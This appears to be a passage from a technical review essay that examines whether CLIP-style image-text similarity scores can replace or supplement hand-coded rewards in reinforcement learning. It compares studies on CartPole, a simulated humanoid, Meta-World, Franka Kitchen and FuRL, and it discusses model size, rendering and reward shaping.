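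Researchers knew about this leak before anyone used CLIP as a reward. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that episode endings reveal information about the task even when the agent cannot see the reward. The experimenters removed all variable-length episodes and replaced the endings in their robot tasks with penalties. *DERAIL* (2020) isolates the effect in an environment with three states, where the agent can either move back and forth between two of them or enter the third and end the episode. One version gives a reward of +1 for every step, and the other gives −1. An algorithm biased towards long episodes does well in the +1 version and badly in the −1 version, regardless of what it has learned about the task.

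It is unclear whether the CLIP agents received the rewards that replaced the early endings. Rocamonde and colleagues write that "the agent receives a negative reward" for dropping the pole and a positive one for reaching the flag. These rewards probably belong only to the environment's own reward, which is the standard of comparison, because the paper describes computing training rewards from CLIP instead of from the environment. If the CLIP agents received them too, they would have learned partly from a hand-coded signal, and the CartPole result would no longer be evidence for a zero-shot reward. The contrast between the two versions of MountainCar would still hold, since both would have included the same bonus at the flag.

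### Later tests on CartPole

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, repeated the CartPole test with the same goal sentence and five seeds, but made the actions continuous so that they could train with SAC. Agents trained on the CLIP score solved the task, as did agents trained on a similar score from BLIP-2, another image-text model. CartPole was the easiest of the paper's seven tasks and the only one that agents solved with either score. The researchers also trained an oracle on the hand-coded reward, which the original study had not done.

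However, Wang and colleagues do not say whether they removed the early ending. They measured CartPole performance by return, and without the early ending, every episode would have the same length and therefore the same return under the standard reward of +1 per step. They must therefore have either kept the early ending or used a different reward. If they kept it, it alone could explain the CLIP agent's success. This replication is weak evidence for parity until we know which they did.

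Koussios and colleagues disabled early endings in all their environments, used the same prompts for CartPole and MountainCar, and ran CartPole in a different simulator, Isaac Lab. The CartPole agent failed to learn over five seeds with the plain score from ViT-B-16, a CLIP-style model with 86 million parameters.

This failure does not contradict the original result, because the case for parity requires a large model and ViT-B-16 is a small one. The scene also looked different, and the learning algorithm was PPO instead of DQN. But the failure does show that a CLIP score isn't always enough to solve CartPole when episodes no longer end early. Koussios and colleagues measure performance in this test against a true reward, which they list as minus the square of the pole's angular velocity. A pole hanging motionless would also maximize that reward, so they may have meant the pole's angle.

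Fine-tuning about 0.2% of the small CLIP model's parameters on frames from CartPole let the agent learn the task without the true reward. The fine-tuning trains the model to give a frame and its mirror image the same reward, because leaning left is as bad as leaning right, and to give a frame and its upside-down copy different rewards. It never specifies whether the upright or the upside-down frame should score higher, so that preference must have come from CLIP. Before fine-tuning, the small model apparently encoded some information about what an upright pole looks like, but its score was too noisy for PPO to learn from.

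Under the narrow definition, a model fine-tuned in this way is no longer zero-shot. The fine-tuning also requires a person to notice the symmetry. MountainCar has no such symmetry, so Koussios and colleagues used a different rule, which requires the reward to change in proportion to the change in the simulator's state.

### Rendering and model size on the humanoid

Most of the evidence for the two conditions comes from a simulated humanoid in MuJoCo. Rocamonde and colleagues trained it with SAC for 10 million steps per run, using the CLIP score without regularization. They relied on one author's ratings to judge performance and had no agent trained on a hand-coded reward for comparison, so these experiments are not evidence about parity.

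The humanoid had a 100% success rate on five of the eight poses: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of episodes and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. These figures are for the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward across four seeds, so a typical run may have done worse.

Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that standing on one leg may be physically impossible for this robot because its feet are round. Crossed arms and hands on hips both look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers suspect that CLIP cannot detect such small differences. Goal-baseline regularization gave MountainCar a smooth reward, but it did not help with any of these three poses. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the results were about the same as without it, and higher values made them worse.

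To test the effect of rendering, they trained the robot to kneel in three versions of the scene:

| Camera | Textures | Success rate at kneeling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| Original | More realistic | 91% |
| Fixed, angled slightly down | More realistic | 100% |

The new textures raised the success rate by 55 percentage points, and the new camera added another 9. The original camera follows the robot, which according to Rocamonde and colleagues can make some poses impossible to judge. The experiment didn't test the new camera with the original textures, so how much a better view would have helped on its own is unknown. Still, the texture effect is large and agrees with the MountainCar result on a very different task.

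The model-size experiment also used the kneeling task. It compared RN50 with three larger models from OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP. From smallest to largest, these were ViT-L-14, ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14, then the largest publicly available CLIP model. Over two seeds, the success rate was 100% with ViT-bigG-14 and 0% with each of the other three models.

The jump was sharp even though EPIC distance, which compares the CLIP reward with human labels of the frames, improved gradually from one model to the next. SAC may learn nothing useful until reward quality passes some threshold. If so, we can infer little from a model's failure about how close it came to succeeding, and a somewhat better model could solve a task that looks hopeless today. This is probably the best argument for expecting larger models to help.

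However, Rocamonde and colleagues report training with smaller models only for kneeling, although they write that they could learn the four poses in their opening figure only with the largest model. They also chose SAC's settings in preliminary kneeling experiments. If those experiments used the largest model, the settings may have suited its rewards better than the smaller models' rewards. Repeating the comparison on the lotus position or the splits, with settings tuned for each model, would show whether the jump is a general pattern.

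Rocamonde and colleagues could easily have compared CLIP with a hand-coded reward on the humanoid's standing-up task. They write that the environment has a built-in reward for standing up, based on the height of the robot's center of mass, but they never trained an agent on it or used it to score the CLIP agent. They judged standing up by eye, like the other poses. Training one more agent on the built-in reward would have directly tested parity on a robot much more complicated than a cart with a pole. Koussios and colleagues later left the humanoid out of their own experiments because, in their view, it lacks a well-defined true reward.

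### Have larger models removed the failures?

Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger and more capable models to overcome most of the limitations they found. But even a better model can't reliably fill in something the user cares about if the sentence describing the task leaves it out, and they thought this risk would grow as tasks became more complex.

*EVA-CLIP-18B* (2024) soon introduced a larger image-text model, with 17.5 billion parameters, and accuracy on standard image benchmarks rose steadily with model size. But good accuracy on photographs does not guarantee a good reward. A direct test of the forecast would require training agents on the plain score from several newer, larger models, used as released, for the crossed-arms or hands-on-hips task. Such a test is hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026.

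Koussios and colleagues come closest, running CartPole with SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP 2, two image-text models from 2025. But they first trained each model to predict the true reward, so that it could partly solve the task before the experiment began. They did this to study their fine-tuning method on a good but imperfect model, and they describe the pretraining as a stand-in for stronger models. They therefore assume that better models will give better rewards, and their experiment cannot test this. They also chose versions about as small as ViT-B-16 and averaged each result over only two seeds.

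Other recent work has used smaller CLIP models than the one that succeeded at kneeling. *MVR* (2026) reruns the method of Rocamonde and colleagues as a baseline. To match the size of its own video model, it uses ViT-H-14, which scored 0% in the original experiment. A weak result for that baseline would not be evidence for or against the forecast. *Reward-Zero* uses ViT-B/32. In a check on 18 pairs of frames in which the robot made progress, its CLIP-based score rose in 13. The score from the best alternative, in which a larger model describes each frame in words, rose in 12.

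Speed is one reason to stay with small models. *Reward-Zero* reports about 5 milliseconds per frame for CLIP and about 2 seconds for the captioning model. Scoring the 10 million steps of one humanoid run one frame at a time would take about 14 hours with CLIP and more than seven months with the captioning model. Processing frames in batches shortens both times, but a reward model still has to score millions of frames, so its speed matters more than it would in photo classification.

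Some researchers instead use models that can discuss an image in words. Wang and colleagues show such a model two frames, ask which one is closer to the goal, and train a reward function on the answers. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) also learns from model-generated preferences and reports better results than hand-coded rewards on several tasks. This result supports the broader idea that a text description can replace an engineer's formula, but it does not show that the CLIP score itself has improved.

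The forecast is also more plausible for some failures than for others. A larger model may well be better at telling crossed arms from hanging arms, which requires noticing a small visual detail. Spatial relations look harder, since Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found that newer encoders share CLIP's trouble with left and right. Depth is also a problem. In 2026, Koussios and colleagues changed a reaching task so that only the distance seen from above counted, citing the limited depth perception of current models. A robot arm needs this kind of information to push, grasp or insert things.

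## The case against parity on Meta-World

The evidence for the plain CLIP score is much weaker for robot arms than for CartPole. Four studies from 2022 to 2025 tested it on tasks such as opening a drawer, and in every study it failed or lagged behind other methods. Most of these tests used Meta-World, but the earliest used a simulated kitchen.

### Sentences against images as goals

Cui and colleagues used Franka Kitchen, in which a robot arm turns burner knobs and opens doors. They ranked frames from successful and failed attempts and measured the share of the top 25 in which the goal condition held. Picking frames at random would give 11.4% on average, the share of goal frames in the collection.

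The user could describe the goal with images from the same simulated scene, photographs from the internet, drawings or a sentence. In each case, the method compared changes instead of single images. Let $\mathbf{v}_0$ and $\mathbf{v}_t$ be the embeddings of the first and the current frame, and let $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ be the embeddings of the starting condition and the goal, such as a closed and an open microwave. The similarity is

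$$\cos(\mathbf{v}_t - \mathbf{v}_0,\ \mathbf{g} - \mathbf{b})$$

Subtracting the first frame removes most of the constant background. Goal-baseline regularization has a similar purpose, so this test was more favorable to the sentences than one using the plain CLIP score would be. The table gives the CLIP results in percent.

| Task | Random choice | Sentence | Internet photographs | Images of the same scene |
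|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burner knob 2 | 4.9 | 0 | 13.3 | 100 |
| Burner knob 3 | 10.9 | 0 | 17.7 | 98 |
| Left hinged door | 5.7 | 8 | 77 | 91 |
| Right hinged door | 5.3 | 46 | 83.7 | 100 |
| Sliding door | 33.4 | 4 | 80.3 | 62 |
| Microwave | 8.0 | 1 | 92 | 94 |
| Average | 11.4 | 9.8 | 60.7 | 90.8 |

On average, sentences did slightly worse than chance, and they did clearly better only for the right hinged door. For the sliding door, a third of all frames showed the goal but only one in 25 of the top-ranked frames did, so an agent trained on this similarity might learn to leave the door shut. Drawings, which are not very realistic, averaged 41.9%.

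The paper's headline result, a nearly 14-fold improvement over random choice, is for internet photographs, which averaged 37% on a harder version of the test that mixed frames from all the tasks. Sentences scored 0% on every task in that version.

This comparison may be somewhat unfair to language. In a separate check, Cui and colleagues found that straight-line distance worked better for sentences than the cosine did, but their ranking results use the cosine. They also recommend averaging over several goal images to reduce noise. Neither point is likely to explain a gap of 50 to 80 percentage points.

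The study's main policy-learning result also used internet photographs as goals. Those policies reached 90.8% of expert performance, compared with 80.7% for imitation. This supports using CLIP to compare images, but it is not evidence that a sentence can replace a hand-coded reward.

### One score per episode

In *RoboCLIP*, Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to fix one obvious weakness of CLIP, which is that a single frame contains no motion. They used S3D, a model trained on short clips of people doing everyday activities, paired with descriptions of those activities. The clips included no robots.

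For each episode, the program records 128 frames and reduces them to 32, the clip length on which S3D was trained. It embeds the clip as $\mathbf{z}^v$ and the task description as $\mathbf{z}^d$, then pays a single reward at the end:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{before the last step} \\ \mathbf{z}^d \cdot \mathbf{z}^v & \text{at the last step} \end{cases}$$

The description can be a sentence or a demonstration video. With sentences, the researchers tested three Meta-World tasks:

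- Drawer-Close, with "robot closing green drawer"
- Door-Close, with "robot closing black box"
- Button-Press, with "robot pushing red button"

The agents learned with PPO, and their policies took the simulator's state as input. Before any training on the true reward, these text-trained agents earned more than twice as much of it on all three tasks as agents trained with GAIL and AIRL, two imitation methods that each learned a reward from one demonstration. Sontakke and colleagues write that the text-trained agents could complete the tasks at this point.

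This is the best result for a text-based reward on Meta-World, and it required no fine-tuning of the video model. But GAIL and AIRL usually need many demonstrations, so beating them with one is much easier than matching a hand-coded reward.

#### Similarity reward first, true reward afterwards

The agent first trained on the similarity reward for a fixed number of steps. The researchers then picked the version that scored highest on the true reward and continued training it on that reward.

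Only performance at the end of the first stage is evidence for or against parity. An agent that does well after the second stage has learned from the hand-coded reward, so its final performance can show at most that the sentence gave it a useful head start. Even the first-stage results depend on the true reward, because Sontakke and colleagues used it to choose which version of the agent to keep. They acknowledge that outside a simulator a person would have to monitor the agent instead.

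A fair test of parity would compare the first-stage agent with one trained on the dense reward from the beginning. Sontakke and colleagues mention such an agent when they describe the three text tasks, but their chart for those tasks does not include it. They plot dense-reward agents in two other experiments, but the task description in those was a video, so the comparisons cannot show how well a text description works.

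One further experiment comes closer. The researchers took the embedding of a video of a robot pushing a button, subtracted the embedding of the word "button" and added that of "drawer". They report that an agent trained with the resulting embedding scored higher on Drawer-Close than agents trained with the dense task reward or the sentence alone. The result still depends on a demonstration video. It also suggests that the dense-reward agent had not trained well, since it scored lower on the reward it was trained to maximize.

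#### Matching sentences to tasks

Before training any agents, Sontakke and colleagues tested whether S3D worked on Meta-World at all. They collected 10 videos per task, ranging from poor to good attempts. For every pairing of a task with a sentence, they computed the correlation between the similarity score and the task's true reward, which gave a grid of tasks against sentences.

For each task, the correct sentence gave the highest correlation. This is a sensible check, because a model that simply gave higher scores to videos with more movement would produce similar correlations for every sentence. But with only ten videos, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

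The grid is also weak evidence of whether an agent can finish a task. It included the sentence "robot turning faucet", yet text-trained agents did not fully solve Faucet-Open or Coffee-Push, two of the harder tasks. On such tasks, the arm sometimes approached the object but did not complete the job. Adding one demonstration with the robot's actions raised the reward by about 200%, so the text-trained agents had earned about a third as much without it.

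The three successful tasks (closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button) all require one push in roughly the right direction. Opening a faucet or pushing a cup to a particular place requires more precise contact. The video score may therefore be precise enough to reward the right kind of movement but not the right result.

#### CLIP on the last frame

Sontakke and colleagues also replaced S3D with ordinary CLIP. The episode's only reward was the similarity CLIP computed between the last frame and a sentence. They report that this reward gave no useful signal and that the agent performed very poorly. They say this is because CLIP recognizes the objects in a frame but has no information about motion or task completion.

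This result is weaker evidence against CLIP than it looks, because the comparison changed both the model and the kind of task description. The successful agents in the same chart learned from demonstration videos, while the CLIP agent had only a sentence. Some of CLIP's disadvantage could come from the use of language, as in Franka Kitchen, rather than from the lack of motion information.

Another difference is that Rocamonde and colleagues use CLIP to score every step instead of only the last one. This lets an agent learn that a half-open drawer is better than a closed one even if it closes the drawer again later, which it could not learn from a score on the last frame alone. The experiment shows that CLIP is a poor replacement for S3D in this method, but a fair test of the CLIP reward has to give the reward at every step.

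### Seven tasks with a score at every step

Wang and colleagues ran that test, using the plain CLIP score as a baseline for their own method, which learns from a larger model's preferences between frames. The tasks were CartPole, three from Meta-World, and three from SoftGym that simulate cloth, rope or water. All agents had the same learning settings and observed the simulator's state, so only the reward differed.

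They also trained three kinds of reference agent. One learned directly from the hand-coded reward, and another from a sparse reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The third learned from a reward function trained on pairs of frames, each labeled by which frame had the higher hand-coded reward. Training on these true preferences shows how well the preference method can work when every label is correct.

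The table below gives the results for the CLIP agents. Its last column compares agents trained on the larger model's preferences with agents trained on true preferences.

| Task | Sentence for CLIP | Agent trained on the CLIP score | Model's preferences against true preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | "pole vertically upright on top of the cart" | Solved the task | About equal |
| Open Drawer | "The drawer is opened." | Struggled | About equal |
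| Soccer | "The soccer ball is in the goal." | Struggled | About equal |
| Sweep Into | "The green cube is in the hole." | Struggled | Better |
| Fold Cloth | A diagonal fold, corner to corner | Folded less accurately than the preference method | Worse |
| Straighten Rope | "The blue rope is straightened." | Did not fully straighten the rope | About equal |
| Pass Water | Container near the red circle, little water spilled | Left the glass in place or spilled a lot | About equal |

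Wang and colleagues' preference method beat the CLIP score on all seven tasks and roughly matched the hand-coded reward on most of them, so the CLIP score must have fallen short of the hand-coded reward on most tasks. The exact gap on each task is less certain because they published the results as learning curves without a table of final success rates.

The text version of RoboCLIP also did poorly on the three Meta-World tasks. Wang and colleagues write that this agrees with the original RoboCLIP results, but that study reported that text-trained agents could complete closing and pressing tasks. Wang and colleagues tested different tasks, and opening a drawer is harder than closing one, so the two studies don't really conflict.

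#### Were the tasks simply too hard?

An agent can fail because its reward is bad or because the task is hard to learn with any reward. The reference agents help separate these explanations because they used the same algorithm. Wang and colleagues also made changes that should have helped CLIP. They started the gripper close to the object, moved the camera to put the object near the center of the image, and made the robot transparent so it could not block the view.

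The deformable-object tasks require very little motor skill. In Pass Water, the agent controls only how far the glass moves along a line. In Fold Cloth, the gripper already holds a corner of the cloth, and each action is the point on the table where it should put that corner. In Straighten Rope, the robot already holds both ends. Failures on these tasks are hard to blame on exploration, because the agent never has to find or grasp anything.

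Some of the sentences were difficult for CLIP. The one for Pass Water combines a distance (the container should be as close to the circle as possible) with a negative condition ("without causing too many water droplets to spill"). An image-text model that mostly recognizes objects could match it to any frame that shows a container, water and a red circle. But "The drawer is opened." did not work either, and it is about as simple as a task description can be.

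Hand-coded rewards can be flawed too. On Sweep Into, the agent trained on the larger model's preferences did better than the agent trained on true preferences, which come from the hand-coded reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that this was because Meta-World's reward for the task includes a bonus for grasping the cube, which the robot does not need to do. A text-based reward can therefore beat a preference method based on the hand-coded reward, although the plain CLIP score did not do so in this study.

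### A second run with higher scores

A year later, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the three Meta-World tests in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*. Their own method uses a large vision-language model to rate single frames as bad, average or good, and trains a reward function on the ratings. They reused the earlier study's sentences and its code for the CLIP score, but both the CLIP score and the text version of RoboCLIP did better than in that study.

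Neither paper gives final success rates for these agents in its text or tables, so the comparison below lists the reported results and the known differences.

| | Wang and colleagues | Luu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | Struggled on all three tasks | Higher than before, but with large fluctuations |
| Text version of RoboCLIP | Poor on all three tasks | Higher than before, but with large fluctuations |
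| Preference method from the first study | Strong on all three tasks | Similar on Sweep Into and Open Drawer, lower on Soccer |
| Runs per result | 5 | 3 |
| Spread on the charts | Standard error | Standard deviation |
| Code for RoboCLIP | From its developers | Rebuilt within the first study's code |
| Code for training the policy | Based on PEBBLE, a preference-learning method | Based on a rating-learning method similar to PEBBLE |
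| Large model that supplied the feedback | Gemini-Pro | Gemini-1.5-Pro |
| Limit on questions to that model | 20,000 | 10,000 |

The last two rows may explain why the preference method did worse on Soccer, but they can't explain the higher CLIP scores, because CLIP agents don't use the large model's feedback. The sentences and the CLIP code were the same, so the remaining possible explanations for the higher scores are the policy training, the details of the environment and chance. Luu and colleagues report the discrepancy but don't explain it.

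Chance could account for a good part of the result. Luu and colleagues measured each success rate over 10 episodes, so one run's result can change only in steps of 10 percentage points. If an agent's real success rate is 30%, a measurement over 10 episodes has a standard error of about 14 points. Averaging three runs reduces this error, but a single lucky agent can still shift the average.

The fluctuations also make an agent's score depend on when the researchers measure it. An agent might succeed often after 600,000 steps and rarely after 700,000. Luu and colleagues, who trained for a million steps, attribute the instability to noise in the similarity scores. A user who stopped training at the wrong moment would get a bad policy, and without a true reward they would struggle to tell which moment was right.

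Both groups also used CLIP as a baseline for their own methods, so they had little reason to tune it. They got different results from the same CLIP code and sentences, which suggests that a third group could do better still. The claim that CLIP scores fail completely on these tasks is therefore too strong. Luu and colleagues write that the scores "provide useful learning signals".

But a useful signal is still far from parity. The rating method beat the other text-based rewards in six of seven comparisons. Three of the seven were Meta-World tasks, so it won at least two of those. The other four were household tasks in ALFRED, a simulated home in which an agent follows instructions such as "Pick up the bread." The rating method was well ahead of the similarity scores in ALFRED, even though every agent started with three human demonstrations per task.

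Both studies also used the same three of Meta-World's 50 tasks, so little is known about how the CLIP score would do on the other 47.

### Why a near miss looks like a success

A plausible explanation for the failures is that success in these tasks depends on small visual details. In CartPole, the pole is one of the largest things in the image, and its angle changes a lot when it falls. In a manipulation task, most of the image is table and background, and the part that shows whether the robot succeeded may be only a few pixels wide.

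Luu and colleagues rendered their images at 224 by 224 pixels. If the image covers one metre of table from left to right, one centimetre is about 2.2 pixels, and a cube that stops 3 centimetres short of a hole is about 7 pixels away from success. A CLIP model such as ViT-L-14 divides the image into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels before processing it, so this near miss differs from a success by about half the width of one square.

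The network can in principle detect such a change, because it receives every pixel. But the change must still affect the embedding after pooling combines 256 squares into one, and it must raise the similarity to the sentence by more than irrelevant changes do. Irrelevant changes, such as a shadow or a different arm position, may affect dozens of squares.

The visible arm is a particular problem because it is large, moves constantly, and often covers the object at the moment that matters most, when the gripper touches it. Cui and colleagues found that the similarity was sensitive to the arm and write that their method often required removing it from the image.

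With the arm removed, however, the image stays the same until the object moves, so the CLIP score gives no reward for reaching towards the drawer handle. A hand-coded dense reward can increase with every centimetre of that approach. Wang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by starting the gripper near the object. Their preference method still learned with the gripper invisible, so the missing arm cannot be the main reason for CLIP's failure.

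The sentences also depend on spatial relations, which CLIP handles badly. "The green cube is in the hole" and "The soccer ball is in the goal" each name two objects that are visible in every frame of the episode, so a model that checks which objects are present would not score the final frame higher than the others. Cui and colleagues limit their method to tasks with a clear visual change other than a change in position, which excludes sweeping a cube into a hole and kicking a ball into a goal.

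Drawers pose a different problem because they can be partly open. Meta-World counts the task as a success once the drawer extends past a threshold, but a drawer that is halfway out is also open in the ordinary sense. The task description doesn't specify how far to pull, so even a model that interpreted images perfectly could give the same score to a drawer halfway out and one past the threshold.

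Larger models have trouble with these distinctions too. Luu and colleagues had Gemini rate frames from expert attempts as "good" or "bad" and compared the ratings with the true success test. The ratings matched the test 90% of the time on Sweep Into, but only 65% on Drawer Open and 67% on Soccer. When Wang and colleagues asked a large model to choose between two frames, it made more mistakes the closer the frames were in task progress.

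Agents still learned from this imperfect feedback, probably in part because both methods trained a separate reward network on thousands of answers, which averages out many individual errors. The CLIP score has no such step. If CLIP scores a particular near miss too highly, it does so every time, and the agent can learn to exploit the error.

### The defenders' reply

A defender of CLIP rewards can reply that the manipulation studies tested a weak version of the method, because they used a smaller CLIP model and less realistic scenes than Rocamonde and colleagues called for.

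The objection about model size is hard to check because none of the four papers specifies which version of CLIP it used:

- Cui and colleagues published in 2022, before ViT-bigG-14 existed, so they must have used something smaller than the model that learned to kneel.
- Sontakke and colleagues describe their CLIP as trained on ImageNet. This cannot be right for the original CLIP, which learned from captioned images on the internet, so it is unclear which model they ran.
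- Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's original CLIP. The largest version that OpenAI released was a ViT-L-14, and a model of that size scored 0% at kneeling.
- Luu and colleagues reused the code of the previous study and probably its model as well.

So most or all of these results probably come from models that Rocamonde and colleagues would have expected to fail. This is a serious gap in the case against parity, but someone could fill it with little effort by running the existing code for the three Meta-World tasks with ViT-bigG-14 and five seeds. If the agents then opened the drawer reliably, the current evidence would mostly apply to small models.

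A positive result is far from certain. Performance jumped with model size on a task in which the robot's whole body changes shape, and that jump may not carry over to a task in which a cube moves by 7 pixels.

A defender can also point out that Wang and colleagues used plain cosine similarity, without the goal-baseline regularization that had helped in MountainCar. For the drawer task, a suitable baseline might be "a drawer". However, the comparison of changes in Franka Kitchen subtracted a starting condition in much the same way, and sentences still did no better than chance.

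The rendering objection also has some merit, because none of these studies tested Meta-World or Franka Kitchen with the kind of realistic textures that had been decisive in MountainCar. Similarity scores also lagged in ALFRED, whose kitchens look more like photographs than Meta-World's bare table does. But many of ALFRED's instructions describe a sequence of actions, such as putting a cup in the fridge and taking it out again, which no single image can match.

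The Franka Kitchen results are harder to reconcile with this objection. For the microwave, using real photographs from the internet identified the right simulated frames 92% of the time, while using a sentence did so 1% of the time, with the same encoder and the same rendered frames. The unrealistic rendering had not hidden the relevant information, since CLIP could evidently connect a real open microwave with a simulated one, though it failed to connect either to the words.

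Real video did not help CLIP in the same study. Cui and colleagues repeated the ranking test on clips of people opening doors, drawers and boxes, with frames from other real clips as goals. In the easiest version, CLIP picked correct frames 47% of the time, compared with 90% for each of two encoders trained only on ImageNet. The clips were shaky, and hands often blocked the view. The test also involved no sentences, so it does not directly test a text-based reward. But the result counts against the idea that realistic images alone would make CLIP good at recognizing whether a drawer is open.

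## The case for adding CLIP rewards to hand-coded ones

Some researchers who find the similarity score too noisy to replace a hand-coded reward still use it as a supplement. The agent's reward is then a sum,

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \rho\, r_t^{\text{VLM}}$$

where $r^{\text{task}}$ is the hand-coded reward, $r^{\text{VLM}}$ is the score from the image-text model, and $\rho$ is a weight. The score gives the agent something to follow before it can earn the task reward, and the task reward corrects the agent when the score misleads it. This gives up much of what made text-based rewards attractive, because somebody still has to write at least a success test. The claimed benefit is that the agent needs fewer steps.

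### How the score traps an agent

In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added an image-text model's score to a sparse task reward on ten Meta-World tasks. They usually used LIV, a model designed for robot control, and set $\rho$ to 0.05. Simply adding the LIV score lowered average success after a million steps from 37% with the task reward alone to 28%.

On the door-opening task, training with the sparse reward alone gave a 50% success rate, and adding the LIV score reduced it to zero. Fu and colleagues plot a failure in which the gripper moves to where it would be after opening the door, without touching the handle. They call such a score fuzzy, meaning it captures the rough content of the scene but gets important details wrong.

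The gripper is stuck in a local optimum: any small change in its behavior lowers the reward, even though a very different behavior would earn much more. The score is a cosine, which lies between −1 and 1, so with $\rho = 0.05$ it can change the reward by at most 0.1 per step. A step at the goal earns an extra 1, so opening the door would earn far more reward than hovering beside it. But until the arm first opens the door by chance, the task reward is the same at every step, and the agent can learn only from differences in the score. If moving back to the handle lowers the score, the agent learns not to do it.

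Changing the weight $\rho$ doesn't solve this. Fu and colleagues found that large values usually distracted the agent from the task reward, while small ones could make learning slower or less consistent.

### FuRL's two corrections

FuRL corrects the score with data from the task and uses a second agent to get the first one out of traps.

For the correction, Fu and colleagues leave the image-text model unchanged and add a small network after each of its two encoders. They train only these two networks, using a ranking loss on pairs of frames:

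$$\ell = \max\big(0,\ r^{\text{VLM}}(o^-) - r^{\text{VLM}}(o^+) + \delta\big)$$

Here $o^+$ is the frame that should score higher, $o^-$ is the other frame, and the margin $\delta$ is 0.1. If the better frame scores 0.32 and the worse one 0.30, the loss is 0.08, and it is zero once the better frame scores at least 0.1 higher.

After the agent's first success, frames from successful episodes should outrank frames from failed ones, and later frames of a successful episode should outrank earlier ones. Before then, there are no successful episodes to compare, so FuRL ranks failed frames by how close their embeddings are to the embedding of an image of the finished task.

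The second agent learns from the sparse task reward alone, so a misleading language score cannot trap it. The two agents take turns within an episode, switching after 50, 100, 150 or 200 steps, and both learn from all the data they collect. If the first agent moves the gripper to the wrong side of the door, the second may wander from there to the handle. The agents stop alternating once they have collected 2,500 frames from successful episodes, and the evaluation uses only the agent that receives the language score.

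The table gives average success rates over the ten tasks, with five seeds per task. The goal position stays fixed within each run.

| Reward and method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Sparse task reward only | 37% |
| Similarity score only, with or without goal-baseline regularization | 0% |
| Task reward plus LIV score | 28% |
| The same, with alternating agents | 54% |
| The same, with fine-tuning after the first success | 70% |
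| The same, with a goal image before the first success (full FuRL) | 76% |

The similarity score on its own failed even at closing a drawer, which the sparse agent did in every run. Alternating the LIV agent with a second agent added 26 percentage points, more than the 22 points from the two fine-tuning steps together. Fine-tuning also depends on this alternation, because most of its training pairs require a success. Without the second agent, FuRL failed completely on some tasks, including pressing a button and opening a door.

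Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with CLIP in place of LIV. Adding the plain CLIP score to the task reward gave 38%, about the same as the 37% without it. The full FuRL method reached 70% with CLIP, so nearly all of the gain came from what FuRL adds to the zero-shot score.

The gain was also smaller when the goal position changed between episodes, with the sparse-reward agent averaging 49.8% success and FuRL 64.6%. Success at pushing a puck to the goal fell from 80% to 6%, partly because the arm sometimes hid the puck or the goal from the camera. No method solved the peg-insertion or pick-and-place tasks, which require several steps in the right order. Fu and colleagues trained no agent on Meta-World's dense rewards, so their results show that FuRL improves on a sparse reward but not whether it matches a dense one.

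### Paying for changes in the score

A different correction leaves the score alone and changes how the agent earns it. In the plain sum, an agent that finds a high-scoring position collects the score again at every step it stays there. Potential-based shaping pays for the change in the score instead. If $\Phi(s)$ is the score in state $s$, the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

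With $\gamma$ close to 1, moving from a score of 0.24 to 0.28 adds about 0.04 to the reward once, and moving back subtracts about the same amount. Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the first and last scores. An agent therefore cannot gain reward by circling through high-scoring states, and under standard conditions the extra reward does not change the best policy.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) compares two ways of supplementing a sparse reward with a learned one: adding the learned reward directly, and rewarding changes in its value. The learned reward came from a network trained on a larger model's preferences, as in the work of Wang and colleagues. Adding it directly helped with opening a window and a microwave, but interfered with learning to press a button, turn a burner knob and switch on a light. Rewarding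 changes in its value sped up learning on every task. This makes a good case for the additive view in general, but the evidence about CLIP is indirect because the network had learned from thousands of comparisons.

### A CLIP score on top of a dense reward

*Reward-Zero* takes on the harder problem of improving a dense hand-coded reward. Its tasks come from ManiSkill, a collection of simulated robot tasks, and its potential is

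$$\Phi(s) = 0.7\cos(\mathbf{v}_s, \mathbf{g}) - 0.3\cos(\mathbf{v}_s, \mathbf{v}_0)$$

where $\mathbf{v}_s$ is CLIP's embedding of the current frame, $\mathbf{g}$ that of the goal sentence and $\mathbf{v}_0$ that of the first frame. The second term is a baseline penalty for looking like the start of the episode. Goal sentences describe the finished state, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open", because captioning models tended to repeat goals phrased as actions even when the robot had not moved.

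To check that the potential rises with progress, the researchers took frames at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion from each of six successful episodes, which gave 18 forward steps. The CLIP potential correctly rose on 13 of these steps (72%), compared with 12 (67%) for the best captioning pipelines. It rose without a dip in only two of the six episodes.

The baseline penalty may account for much of the 72%. In the first frame, $\cos(\mathbf{v}_s, \mathbf{v}_0)$ is exactly 1 because the frame is compared with itself. Any frame that looks different lowers this cosine and so raises the potential, regardless of the goal sentence. This favors a correct result on the first forward step of each episode, which accounts for 6 of the 18 comparisons. If the penalty made all six correct and the other 12 were coin flips, the expected total would be 12, close to the 13 that CLIP achieved. The penalty also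 favors a correct result when the check compares only the first and last frames, where CLIP was right in all six episodes. Rerunning the check without the goal term would show how much the goal sentence contributes.

For training, the potential enters a formula with a bonus that grows near completion:

$$R = r_{\text{base}} + \beta\,\frac{1 + \max(0, \Delta\Phi)}{1 + e^{-k(\Phi - \tau)}}$$

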